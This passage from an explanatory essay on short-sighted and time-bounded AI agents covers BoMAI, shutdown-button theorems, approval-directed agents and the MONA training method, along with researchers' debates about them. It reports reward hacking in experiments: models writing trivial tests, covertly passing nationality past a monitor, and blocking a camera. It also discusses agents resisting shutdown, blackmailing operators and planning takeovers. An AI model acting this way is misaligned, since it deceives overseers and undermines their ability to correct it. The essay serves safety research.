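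The solution is to make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. BoMAI considers a huge collection of possible world models, each of which is a computer program. A program has unlimited memory between episodes to work out what happened outside, but only ℓ cells of memory during an episode to predict the agent's observations and reward. Before seeing any evidence, the agent gives each program a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell multiplies the weight by β. With β = 0.1, a program that needs five more cells than another starts with a hundred-thousandth of the other's weight.

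A program must model the room to predict the operator's replies and rewards. A program that makes reward depend on later tampering must also compute, during the episode, how the agent's actions would affect the world outside the room. That should take more memory, so a small enough β should rule out such programs.

#### What Cohen and colleagues prove

The first set of results concerns BoMAI's ability. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions while BoMAI watches. BoMAI is more likely to ask for such an episode when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so the probability of asking falls towards zero. In the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to earn far more, but do not prove this.

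The safety result is about the world model the agent plans with. A model is benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to some real quantity that does not depend on anything the agent's actions cause outside the room during that episode. As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1.

Three assumptions support these results:

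- The true description of the world, and the mentor's true way of choosing, are among the hypotheses the agent considers. To be sure of this, the agent has to consider an enormous range of them, and no real computer could run it.
- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

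The second assumption is the least certain. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten standard test environments for reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each environment, they took the smallest neural network among agents that scored above the median. An environment described by 4 numbers needed a network 24 units wide, and two environments described by 24 numbers needed widths of 400 and 1,600. The fourfold difference between those two suggests that difficulty matters as well as size. More specifically, the assumption requires that modelling the room plus part of the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They found no data on pairs of environments where one contains the other, and they present their comparison as a sign that the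 assumption is testable.

The guarantee also covers the agent's behaviour only from some unspecified episode onwards, and a reader of the paper noted that this assumes nothing terrible happens before then. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal answer. The agent should learn quickly that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, and that belief is enough to remove its interest in the outside world. A dangerous plan would require detailed knowledge of a world the agent never observes directly, which should take much longer to acquire.

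Computing power is another difficulty. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the design, one critic pointed out that the planner compares every possible sequence of actions. With two actions to choose from, the number of sequences doubles at each step. The critic bet that a group with one person for each sequence would do at least as well. The reply was that a practical version would sample promising sequences instead of searching them all.

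#### Persuasion and threats inside the room

An agent that earns reward from an operator's judgement has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable, because an agent with no ambitions in the outside world gives operators time to notice bad answers and try again. In a later episode, for instance, they could ask it for the best argument against its own proposal.

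Their 2021 paper adds a version based on an existing proposal called AI debate. Two agents in the room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question until the operator decides. In ordinary AI debate, either agent could win by gaining enough power to interfere with the result. In this version, both lose if the door opens before the debate is over.

They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could demand a high reward and threaten to cause damage outside the room, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the damage off. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by leaving the room and doing nothing. This reply works against an open threat but helps less if the operator carries out the agent's plan without knowing it.

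### What patience costs at the shutdown button

The designs so far determine when an agent stops, but they do not make it accept being stopped early. The laundry robot will resist being switched off during its ten minutes if resisting is easy enough. For this reason, davidad agreed with a reader that the timer was hardly a form of corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people.

The agent that gave up 50 facts to disable its shutdown button illustrates Thornley's third theorem, which also covers agents that would make sacrifices to have someone press the button. The proof relies mainly on two of the theorem's conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much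 as Z.

The agent must also be patient in the particular case. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 can fold ten shirts in this step and ten in the next. This outcome, written (10, 10), has a value of 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Folding four fewer shirts now and five more later gives (6, 15), with a value of 19.5. Folding four more now and five fewer later gives (14, 5), with a value of 18.5. So the robot prefers (6, 15) to (10, 10), and (10, 10) to (14, 5).

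Now add the option (10, shutdown), in which the robot folds ten shirts and someone then presses the button. Nothing so far settles how much the robot likes or dislikes being shut down, but by completeness there are only three possibilities:

- It prefers (10, 10) to (10, shutdown). Then by transitivity it also prefers (6, 15) to (10, shutdown), so it will give up four shirts now to prevent the press.
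- It prefers (10, shutdown) to (10, 10). Then it also prefers (10, shutdown) to (14, 5), so it will pass up four extra shirts now to cause the press.
- It is indifferent between them. Then both conclusions follow.

Whatever the robot thinks of shutdown, it will sacrifice four shirts to influence the button. With five shirts at stake in the later step, the sacrifice can be anything up to 5γ:

| Discount factor | Upper limit of the sacrifice now, in shirts |
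|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.95 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees this much, but a particular robot may give up more. If it values shutdown the same as folding no shirts, then at γ = 0.9 the fifteen later shirts are worth 13.5 shirts now, so it would give up all ten of today's to get them.

At γ = 0, (6, 15) is worth 6 and (10, 10) is worth 10, and no number of later shirts can make the first worth more. The robot fails the patience condition but can meet all the others, so the result does not apply to it, and its preferences need not be incoherent. Thornley doubts that such an agent would be much use, since a step lasts only until the next action, and says that it would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

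A time-bounded agent does not escape this way. It is perfectly patient before its deadline, so it will sacrifice up to five shirts if both steps come before the deadline, but none if the deadline falls between them.

But a deadline does help with another of Thornley's worries, which is that if developers try to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button, the dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. The laundry robot can earn at most 10 units before its deadline, so a dislike equivalent to losing 11 units would stop it from resisting shutdown. A deadline doesn't help with Thornley's worry that the dislike might be too narrow, covering the methods seen in training but not a decoy button, a misleading argument or a copy of the agent that ignores the button.

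The timer's penalty can also give the robot a reason to get the button pressed. With C = 100 and a 2% chance of failing to shut itself down, the robot expects to lose 20 units to the penalty, twice what it could earn by folding. If the button is more reliable than the robot's own attempt to shut down, the robot would do better to get someone to press the button straight away.

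## Short-sighted training guided by a far-sighted overseer

An agent that gives future reward no weight could still make useful long-term investments if an overseer looked ahead for it. If the overseer expects a second machine to pay off, it can reward the agent for buying the machine today. The agent then makes only the long-term investments that the overseer considers worthwhile.

### Approval-directed agents

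Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed this division of labour in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". He imagined a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose the action it expected to lead to the best outcome.

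Abram Demski pointed out in 2018 why this approach might prevent manipulation. An agent that tries to maximise future ratings from Hugh, its overseer, has a reason to deceive or brainwash him, because he will then rate it highly. Arthur, the short-sighted agent, instead evaluates a plan to brainwash Hugh by how Hugh would rate it beforehand. Hugh would rate it badly because his judgement is still intact.

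Christiano also thought that an overseer would find it easier to rate actions than outcomes, because scoring outcomes properly would in principle require evaluating the whole future of the universe. Developers could start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together. But Arthur passes up any action whose benefits Hugh would not see.

### Adding approval to the objective

In a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent takes a series of actions to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacks need only one action, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear, but a multi-step hack needs at least two, none of which is enough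 alone. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, because early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long series of actions can take the agent into situations no human understands.

Ordinary training aims at the discounted sum of rewards, and myopic training at its first term alone. MONA adds a term for approval to the myopic objective. For an agent that is in state sᵢ at step i and takes action aᵢ, the MONA objective is

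rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. MONA still optimises one step at a time, so all of its foresight comes from rᴬ.

In the factory example, the agent has ten days to run, and a second machine is on sale only on day 1. The overseer's approval equals the number of units they expect the factory to make from day 2 to day 10.

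| Action on day 1 | Reward today | Approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Buy the machine | 0 | 18 | **18** |
| Begin a nine-day takeover | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approval changes the agent's choice from running the factory to buying the machine. The takeover would yield 10³⁰ units on day 10, but the overseer gives it no approval because they see only a closed factory and no reason to expect anything from it. The agent avoids the takeover as long as the first day's preparations don't look better to the overseer than buying the machine, even if the overseer doesn't recognise them as the start of a takeover.

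Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Much research on overseeing advanced AI aims to widen the spotlight so that people can judge more of what an agent does. MONA is intended to give the agent no incentive to leave the lit area.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about "control incentives". An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could achieve a higher value of its objective by setting that variable directly. Suppose an episode runs to step T. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns an agent taking action aᵢ:

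- An agent under ordinary training has a control incentive over every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T.
- A MONA agent has one over sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof uses a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows showing which variables affect which. In the diagram for ordinary training, the action affects later states, which affect later rewards, and those rewards are part of the objective. The MONA diagram leaves later rewards out of the objective, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

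The theorem assumes that no arrow leads from later states to approval. If the overseer waited to see what happened before approving, later states would affect rᵢᴬ and the agent would again have a reason to control them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on observing the consequences of the agent's action. The overseer can use forecasts, research or the agent's own explanation of why the action is good, though relying on explanations gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer in a single step.

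Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for instance by misleading a human rater.

#### Decoupled approval

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and others at DeepMind considered agents that learn myopically from a supervisor's approval but can tamper with how the training process receives it. Even in this simple setting, standard algorithms give the agent an incentive to tamper. Their remedy, decoupled approval, draws two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor gives feedback on the other.

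Suppose a robot can either fold a shirt, which the supervisor rates 1, or rewire the rating keypad, which the supervisor rates 0. After rewiring, the keypad records 10 whatever the supervisor presses. If the robot receives feedback on the action it carried out, it gets 1 for folding and 10 for rewiring, so it learns to rewire. With decoupled approval, the action being rated is chosen independently of the action carried out. A robot that rewires half the time then gets an average of 5.5 when the feedback is about folding and 5 when it is about rewiring. The false ratings contribute 5 to each average, so the difference comes from the honest ratings, and training reinforces folding.

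This works only if the tampering doesn't favour particular actions. If the rewired keypad recorded 10 for rewiring but left the rating for folding at 1, rewiring would average 5 and the robot would learn to do it. Farquhar and colleagues say that decoupled approval has a similar aim to MONA but makes stronger assumptions.

### Sources of approval

An overseer can obtain approval in many ways, and Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them in roughly decreasing order of safety.

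| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after it | Very restrictive, since the overseer must be able to complete the plan |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Rewards only what the overseer can see the point of |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
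| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary training if the simulator is accurate |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and uses the result | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The methods further down the table base approval on more information about what actually happens, so the agent can learn better strategies but also more hacks.

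### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which a multi-step hack was possible and easy to measure. In each, they compared ordinary training with MONA. For the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024.

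#### Tests and code

In the first environment, the model received a short programming problem in ordinary language. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program. A second language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. The program's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The scoring model's instructions did not reward tests for covering the whole problem. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

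Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. If the task was to count something in a list, for example, the tests might all use an empty list, and a program that always returned zero would pass them. The model's measured reward rose, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests not used in training. The MONA model got a lower measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and confirmed that models under both methods tried the hack during training.

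It is less obvious why the MONA model did not also write trivial tests, since they were correct and should have scored full marks. Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about this in a June 2025 podcast interview (Filan, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). Lindner thought that the scoring model had probably given more comprehensive tests higher scores even though it was not instructed to, and said that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the extra reward for setting up a hack, but something else has to make the reward for the honest first step at least slightly higher. Lindner argued that the scoring model's preference is realistic, because human overseers may not spot a hack but would still find ten near-identical tests odd.

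#### Loan decisions

The second environment tested whether a model would secretly pass on information it was supposed to leave out. The model read an invented loan application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten version. A monitor, also a language model, penalised any direct or indirect mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality pointed to it every time.

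Both methods produced models that almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties, which averaged below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the model from ordinary training made more correct decisions than should have been possible without knowing nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, so its decisions did depend on nationality, although its summaries never stated it. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and the change did not affect it. Each result held across five training runs.

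The team revised the paper in April 2025 and reported that in one experiment they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for using nationality in its summary. The model still passed nationality on covertly instead of mentioning it openly. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The hidden communication was real, but it did not require pressure from the monitor.

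The revised version also examines whether the hack took two coordinated steps. When the researchers held the decision-making model fixed, ordinary training first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, and later a more effective one that needed it. Lindner told Filan that MONA might also fail here under stronger training, because the summary could accidentally depend on nationality and the second step would be rewarded for using that.

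#### The camera

The third environment is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes towards a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, for a reward of 1. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push in two, for a reward of 2. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box always adds more reward than the extra steps take away.

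Here the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimised. They computed the agent's best policy exactly, and took their approval scores from the expected returns of a policy that does the task honestly. The MONA agent, which optimised one step at a time, pushed in a single box, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera.

With a neural network in place of the exact calculation, the contrast was similar. Data that the team released give these rates:

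| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

### Poor approval and outcome-based approval

In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the approval scores to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. As the noise increased, the one-step agent did the task less reliably. Lengthening the horizon compensated for this. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task well without hacking over a range of horizons, but at longer horizons it blocked the camera.

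They call this intermediate design M-step myopia. At each step, the agent counts reward in full over the next M steps and relies on approval instead of reward for anything later. Its incentives are harder to analyse than those of a one-step agent, because reward beyond the current horizon affects how the agent will act at later steps, and those actions affect the reward within the current horizon. A designer would also need to know where the safe range of M ends, and would have no chart showing this in a realistic task.

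Approval that used outcomes caused a more serious failure. In the loan environment, the researchers replaced the scores for the first step with a measure of how well each summary worked in practice. A frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the success of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to pass nationality on to the frozen model, which used it. Changing the applicants' nationalities once again changed the decisions. The hack returned even though the agent was still optimising a single step, because its reward for that step now reflected the outcome.

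### A 2026 replication with learned approval

The camera results above used approval calculated from a policy already known to be good, but a real overseer would not have such a policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the published contrast from the team's released data and then tested approval that a program had learned from examples.

Heath trained two simple classifiers to estimate the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval was calculated from the good policy.

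This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to hack it. Longer training might have produced a competent, honest agent or brought the hacking back.

Lindner said in the interview that the field most needed a realistic demonstration. The team had started with more complex tasks, but language models at the time were too poor at acting over many steps for the training to work. Lindner expected this to be much easier by mid-2025.

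### Limits and advice

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not protect against hacks that take a single step. In the coding environment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code, rather than MONA, discouraged this. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, which makes the size of a step important. Lindner advised Filan to choose the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. A developer might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, rather than let it work for a day and judge the result.

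MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. It removes one reason training would produce them, but an agent might have acquired goals of its own that favour them. Every step towards a hack might also look to the overseer like the best one available.

MONA can also limit an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game baffled experts, who understood only later how good it was. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning to play it.

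Filan, who follows computer Go, thought that this example favoured MONA more than it seemed to. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are harder to appreciate, but a player can often see the point after looking ten moves ahead in a game of about 200. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions, to see how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expected MONA agents to become significantly better than people at some tasks because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he couldn't have come up with it himself.

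For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. Those systems were weak enough, and the stakes low enough, that developers could detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that the monitor misses survives.

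Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots to be helpful, is already close to MONA because people rate individual responses and training typically optimises one response at a time. The choice between MONA and ordinary training matters more for agents that act over many steps.

### Ngo's argument against myopic training

In 2020, well before these experiments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training made the overseer's job much harder and had no clear safety benefit. In ordinary training, an overseer who can't tell whether an agent's email was good can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent. In myopic training, the overseer must judge the email when the agent sends it. To train AlphaGo this way, its developers would have needed to understand the merits of each move in advance, which Ngo thought would have delayed it by years or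 decades.

Ngo's case against the safety benefit begins with a piece of mathematics. Let M(s, a) be the total that a myopic agent receives for taking action a in state s, including approval. For any M, there is an ordinary reward function that makes the same actions optimal for a patient agent:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The equation follows from the definition of optimal long-run value, which is the current reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

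The factory example shows how this works, with γ = 1 and the same ten-day limit. On day 1, M is 10 for running the factory and 18 for buying the machine. The best totals available on day 2 are 9 without the machine and 18 with it. The formula therefore gives a reward of 10 − 9 = 1 for running the factory and 18 − 18 = 0 for buying the machine. Each reward equals the number of units the factory makes that day under that choice. A myopic agent with perfect approval and a patient agent paid by the unit would both buy the machine. Both would benefit from the same kind of reasoning about the future, so Ngo saw no reason to expect myopic training to prevent dangerous plans.

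The equivalence does not hold if the agent can tamper with the training process. Ngo granted that a patient agent would have more reason to look for ways to tamper, but doubted that agents would find them by accident. He thought an agent that succeeded in tampering would probably have intended to, and that the real problem was preventing that intention.

Ngo's objection about manipulation is the most direct challenge to approval. An agent might write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time and plan to fill one with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is influenced by it and approves the opening. If the prediction is too vague to influence the overseer, it is probably also too vague for judging complicated plans. An overseer training an agent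 to build a rocket, for example, would have to know months in advance which nuts and bolts it will need. Ngo concluded that an overseer good enough to train a capable agent would evaluate long-term consequences anyway, which would bring back the incentives that myopia was supposed to remove.

### Replies to Ngo

Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, replied that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward function. A patient agent benefits from any long plan that exploits an error in its reward function, so a small error can make a catastrophic plan the best one available. Small errors in approval are unlikely to have this effect. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. Shah argued that a person approving individual actions would not have approved of the circling.

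Ngo answered that a careful supervisor could also notice the circling during ordinary training and change the reward. For harder tasks, Ngo saw no way to approve of an action except by predicting its consequences. Shah thought people often judge actions by habit and rules of thumb. He also hoped to keep the overseer more capable than the agent by having AI systems help with the judging. They agreed that this was their main disagreement. Ngo also suggested a compromise, "semi-myopia", in which the overseer watches a whole episode and then rates each action separately. This makes judging easier, but it lets outcomes influence the approval, as in the loan experiment with the frozen model.

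Alexander Turner objected that the mathematical equivalence proves too much, because some reward function makes even random behaviour optimal, and random behaviour does not seek power. Turner added that for approval to produce a dangerous agent, many separate judgements would have to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the judgements are not separate if the overseer bases them all on the same prediction of where the plan leads.

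In the nine-day takeover example, an overseer who doesn't see the takeover coming gives the preparations a total of 0 on day 9, and the takeover yields 10³⁰ on day 10. Ngo's formula then makes the equivalent reward on day 9 equal to 0 − 10³⁰. A patient agent would avoid the takeover under that reward function, but only because of an enormous penalty just before the payoff. Designers would hardly think to include a penalty for a plan nobody had anticipated, so the equivalence is correct but gives them little help in writing a safe reward function. However, Ngo's objection applies in full to an overseer who foresaw the 10³⁰ units and cared only about output, because that overseer would approve of the takeover.

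The MONA experiments address part of this dispute. Both methods used the same rewards, so the experiments show that not passing reward back to earlier steps can change what a model learns. They do not settle whether an overseer could give useful approval on a difficult task without being open to manipulation, because the researchers chose the approval themselves and the tasks were limited to two steps or a small grid.

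Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner, who accepted that a manipulative strategy might be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, and the early steps towards a multi-step hack usually look odd to an overseer and earn less approval. Filan offered a counterexample in which an agent that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and more generous. The overseer imagines later giving a favourable rating, takes this as a good sign and approves the action now. Each slightly stronger dose then earns a little more approval, so gradual training could lead to the full hack.

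Lindner didn't object to this story, but said that the outcome was influencing the approval. Filan concluded that MONA is safe with an overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward, or with one who foresees it and understands the bad way it comes about. It can be unsafe with an overseer who predicts the high reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Filan gave another example, an agent that sets up a company to pursue a goal. The overseer can be confident that the company will succeed without knowing what it will do. Lindner said that designers must avoid this kind of approval and that the team had no general method for doing so.

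Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote a somewhat sceptical assessment of the same idea before the MONA paper appeared, and returned to approval-directed agents in 2026. He rejects Christiano's programme for scaling up overseers and agents together because he expects it would never produce AI powerful enough to matter much. But he thinks the basic intuition may be sound, because people sometimes behave like Arthur. Someone who prides themselves on honesty, and admires a person who values it, usually won't trick that person into thinking them honest, even if the trick would certainly work. They judge the plan by what the admired person would think of it now.

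Byrnes sees two remaining obstacles. First, an advanced AI might consider billions of plans, far more than people could check, so it would need a learned imitation of the overseer, and nobody knows what would happen where the imitation was wrong. Second, the overseer's knowledge is limited. If the AI is inventing a new technology and considers a step that involves concepts no human has, even a perfect imitation of a human overseer could not evaluate it. Byrnes does not claim to know whether either can be overcome.

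## The case that short-sighted goals are unnatural and would not last

An overseer can supply the foresight that an agent lacks, but the safety argument still depends on the agent being short-sighted. Some alignment researchers doubt that a highly capable agent would be short-sighted, because they expect training to produce long-term goals in any system that can do important work. Even if training did produce short-sighted goals, an agent able to rewrite itself or build a successor might not keep them.

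### Long-range work needs long-range reasoning

Much of this argument took place in November 2021, in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, a post by Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021). The post sets out a plan for aligning AI built with existing machine-learning methods. The first step is to describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people might want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive anyone. Hubinger's best guess was agents that care only about their next action. Later steps would produce tools for recognising such agents and a way to train them that keeps them in the class.

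Hubinger expected the recognition tools to be the hardest part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the first step was harder and compared it to belling the cat, the fable in which mice agree on a plan that none of them can carry out. He asked how a myopic system would design a nanosystem, meaning molecular machinery powerful enough to change the world's prospects. The nanosystem would have to keep working for hours or days after the AI delivered the design. Yudkowsky argued that the design work as a whole involves looking ahead, even though the transistors in the AI's computer don't look ahead and its individual calculations might not.

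The commenter TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specific consequences far in the future, the AI must have reasoned about those consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading, and Turner later argued for it. If either of two roads to a shop may be closed, you can only reach the shop reliably by choosing your route according to which road is closed. A plan to change the world could meet many such obstacles, so a system that carries it out reliably must take them into account.

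Hubinger accepted the law and agreed that any competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term planning fully. In Hubinger's view, whether an agent is myopic depends on what it is trying to achieve. The main example was an agent that tries only to give the answer HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. These people might plan years ahead, and the agent would have to work out their plans to match them, but it would care only about the match.

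Hubinger claimed that such an agent would not even try to acquire more computing power to improve its imitation. When Yudkowsky asked why not, Hubinger cited Turner's proof that the general tendency to seek power disappears when an agent's objective concerns its actions and observations rather than the state of the world. Hubinger added that this alone was not quite enough.

Other commenters thought that Hubinger had only moved the problem. One, johnswentworth, expected Yudkowsky to answer that the long-range planning was now inside HCH, which would be either the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that was not good enough. Another, dxu, set out what they took to be Yudkowsky's position and asked whether any sufficiently powerful objective might be non-myopic. If so, an imitator would either fail to capture the planning that made the original useful or capture it along with whatever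 made the original dangerous. On this view, deception and useful planning come from the same reasoning about means and ends, and a simple restriction such as myopia can't remove one and keep the other. dxu compared Hubinger's proposals to a perpetual-motion machine with extra gears, which make the impossible step harder to find.

Hubinger agreed that an agent imitating a deceptive process would deceive, and said the solution was to imitate a process that would not. Nobody could run HCH directly, because it would need far too many people, so imitation would make a safe process practical. Hubinger conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough and suggested stronger objectives, such as finding the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgement with the evidence.

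This reply shows that an agent can, without contradiction, reason about the distant future and care only about its present answer. But the agent needs a safe and highly capable process to imitate, and Hubinger offered candidates rather than a worked example. Yudkowsky also doubted that imitation would work. He predicted that faithful imitations of people would arrive years too late, and that imperfect ones would kill everyone if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work.

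### From thinking about the future to caring about it

TekhneMakre's own objection was that short-sighted goals are possible but very unlikely in a system that thinks about the long term. In the comments on Hubinger's post, TekhneMakre distinguished several kinds of myopia and argued that losing one tends to mean losing the next:

1. Training rewards the system only for the task in front of it.
2. The task is to give answers that work out well in the distant future.
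3. To give such answers, the system reasons about distant consequences.
4. A system that reasons about distant consequences will, by default, come to pursue some of them.
5. A system that pursues distant consequences will almost certainly deceive people.

Hubinger had already accepted the third step and replied to the fourth with "Agree by default but not by necessity", since the first part of the plan is only to work out what a myopic agent could look like. TekhneMakre answered that what happens by default is part of what makes something natural. To imitate a person well, a system has to organise its own thinking, decide what to work out first and plan how to get there. That already means pursuing things other than imitation, and TekhneMakre thought strategic planning against people was only a short step further.

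Ngo raised a similar worry, that a system trained to imitate HCH might acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goals, but said the later steps of the plan were meant to prevent this. Ngo replied that those steps did not explain why myopia was a more natural target than obeying humans. Hubinger answered that people already know how to build myopic optimisers, if they don't need to be competitive, but not obedient ones. Ngo asked which systems Hubinger meant, and the exchange ended there.

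In 2022, TekhneMakre made the argument again, using a rock as the example. An agent that deals with rocks for purely short-term reasons will still learn that a rock is a lasting object with a fixed shape, and that knowledge works just as well over years as over seconds. TekhneMakre thought the same was true of the thinking needed to make things happen, at every level of a mind. Nobody knows how to separate caring about the future from modelling it and affecting it. TekhneMakre predicted that if you searched through possible programs for ones that think about the long term, the first thousand you found would also care about it.

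One reply was that plenty of clever people are short-sighted. Another appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. If an AI could want as many paperclips as possible over all time, it could also want them so urgently that it would take one now over a hundred in a minute. TekhneMakre did not deny that such an agent could exist. But choosing a reward function for training does not determine what a system ends up wanting, and TekhneMakre argued that nobody knows how to train a reliable paperclip maximiser of either kind. The other participant agreed.

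The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't refute TekhneMakre's claim, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and the claim is about which ones training is likely to produce. But the rock example supports only part of that claim. It explains why short-term training would produce knowledge that is useful in the long term, which Hubinger also expected, but not why a system would start to use that knowledge for long-term ends. TekhneMakre's evidence that it would is mainly that nobody has a method for preventing it.

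The post *Myopia Mythology* argues that short-sightedness is common in nature, because every agent needs a model of the world, and a world model is itself myopic. It answers each question as well as it can without regard to any other. If that is right, even far-sighted agents have short-sighted parts. But a world model only makes predictions, and the safety case needs a system that also acts competently.

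### Six routes to caring about later episodes

Berglund (2023), in *Non-myopia stories*, collected ways in which a system could come to care about what happens after its training episode. The example is an AI that collects stamps and receives a reward at the end of each day for that day's stamps. If a whole day counts as one step, this is the same as training with a discount factor of zero. Berglund describes six routes:

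- The AI might imitate a person who has long-term plans, such as a well-known businessman, and take on that person's concern for the future.
- Training might favour long-term goals because they are simpler, since "collect stamps" needs no closing time and "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight" does.
- A second process might select among trained systems according to their results over many days.
- The AI might trade, for instance by accepting stamps today in return for a payment that it has to arrange for tomorrow.
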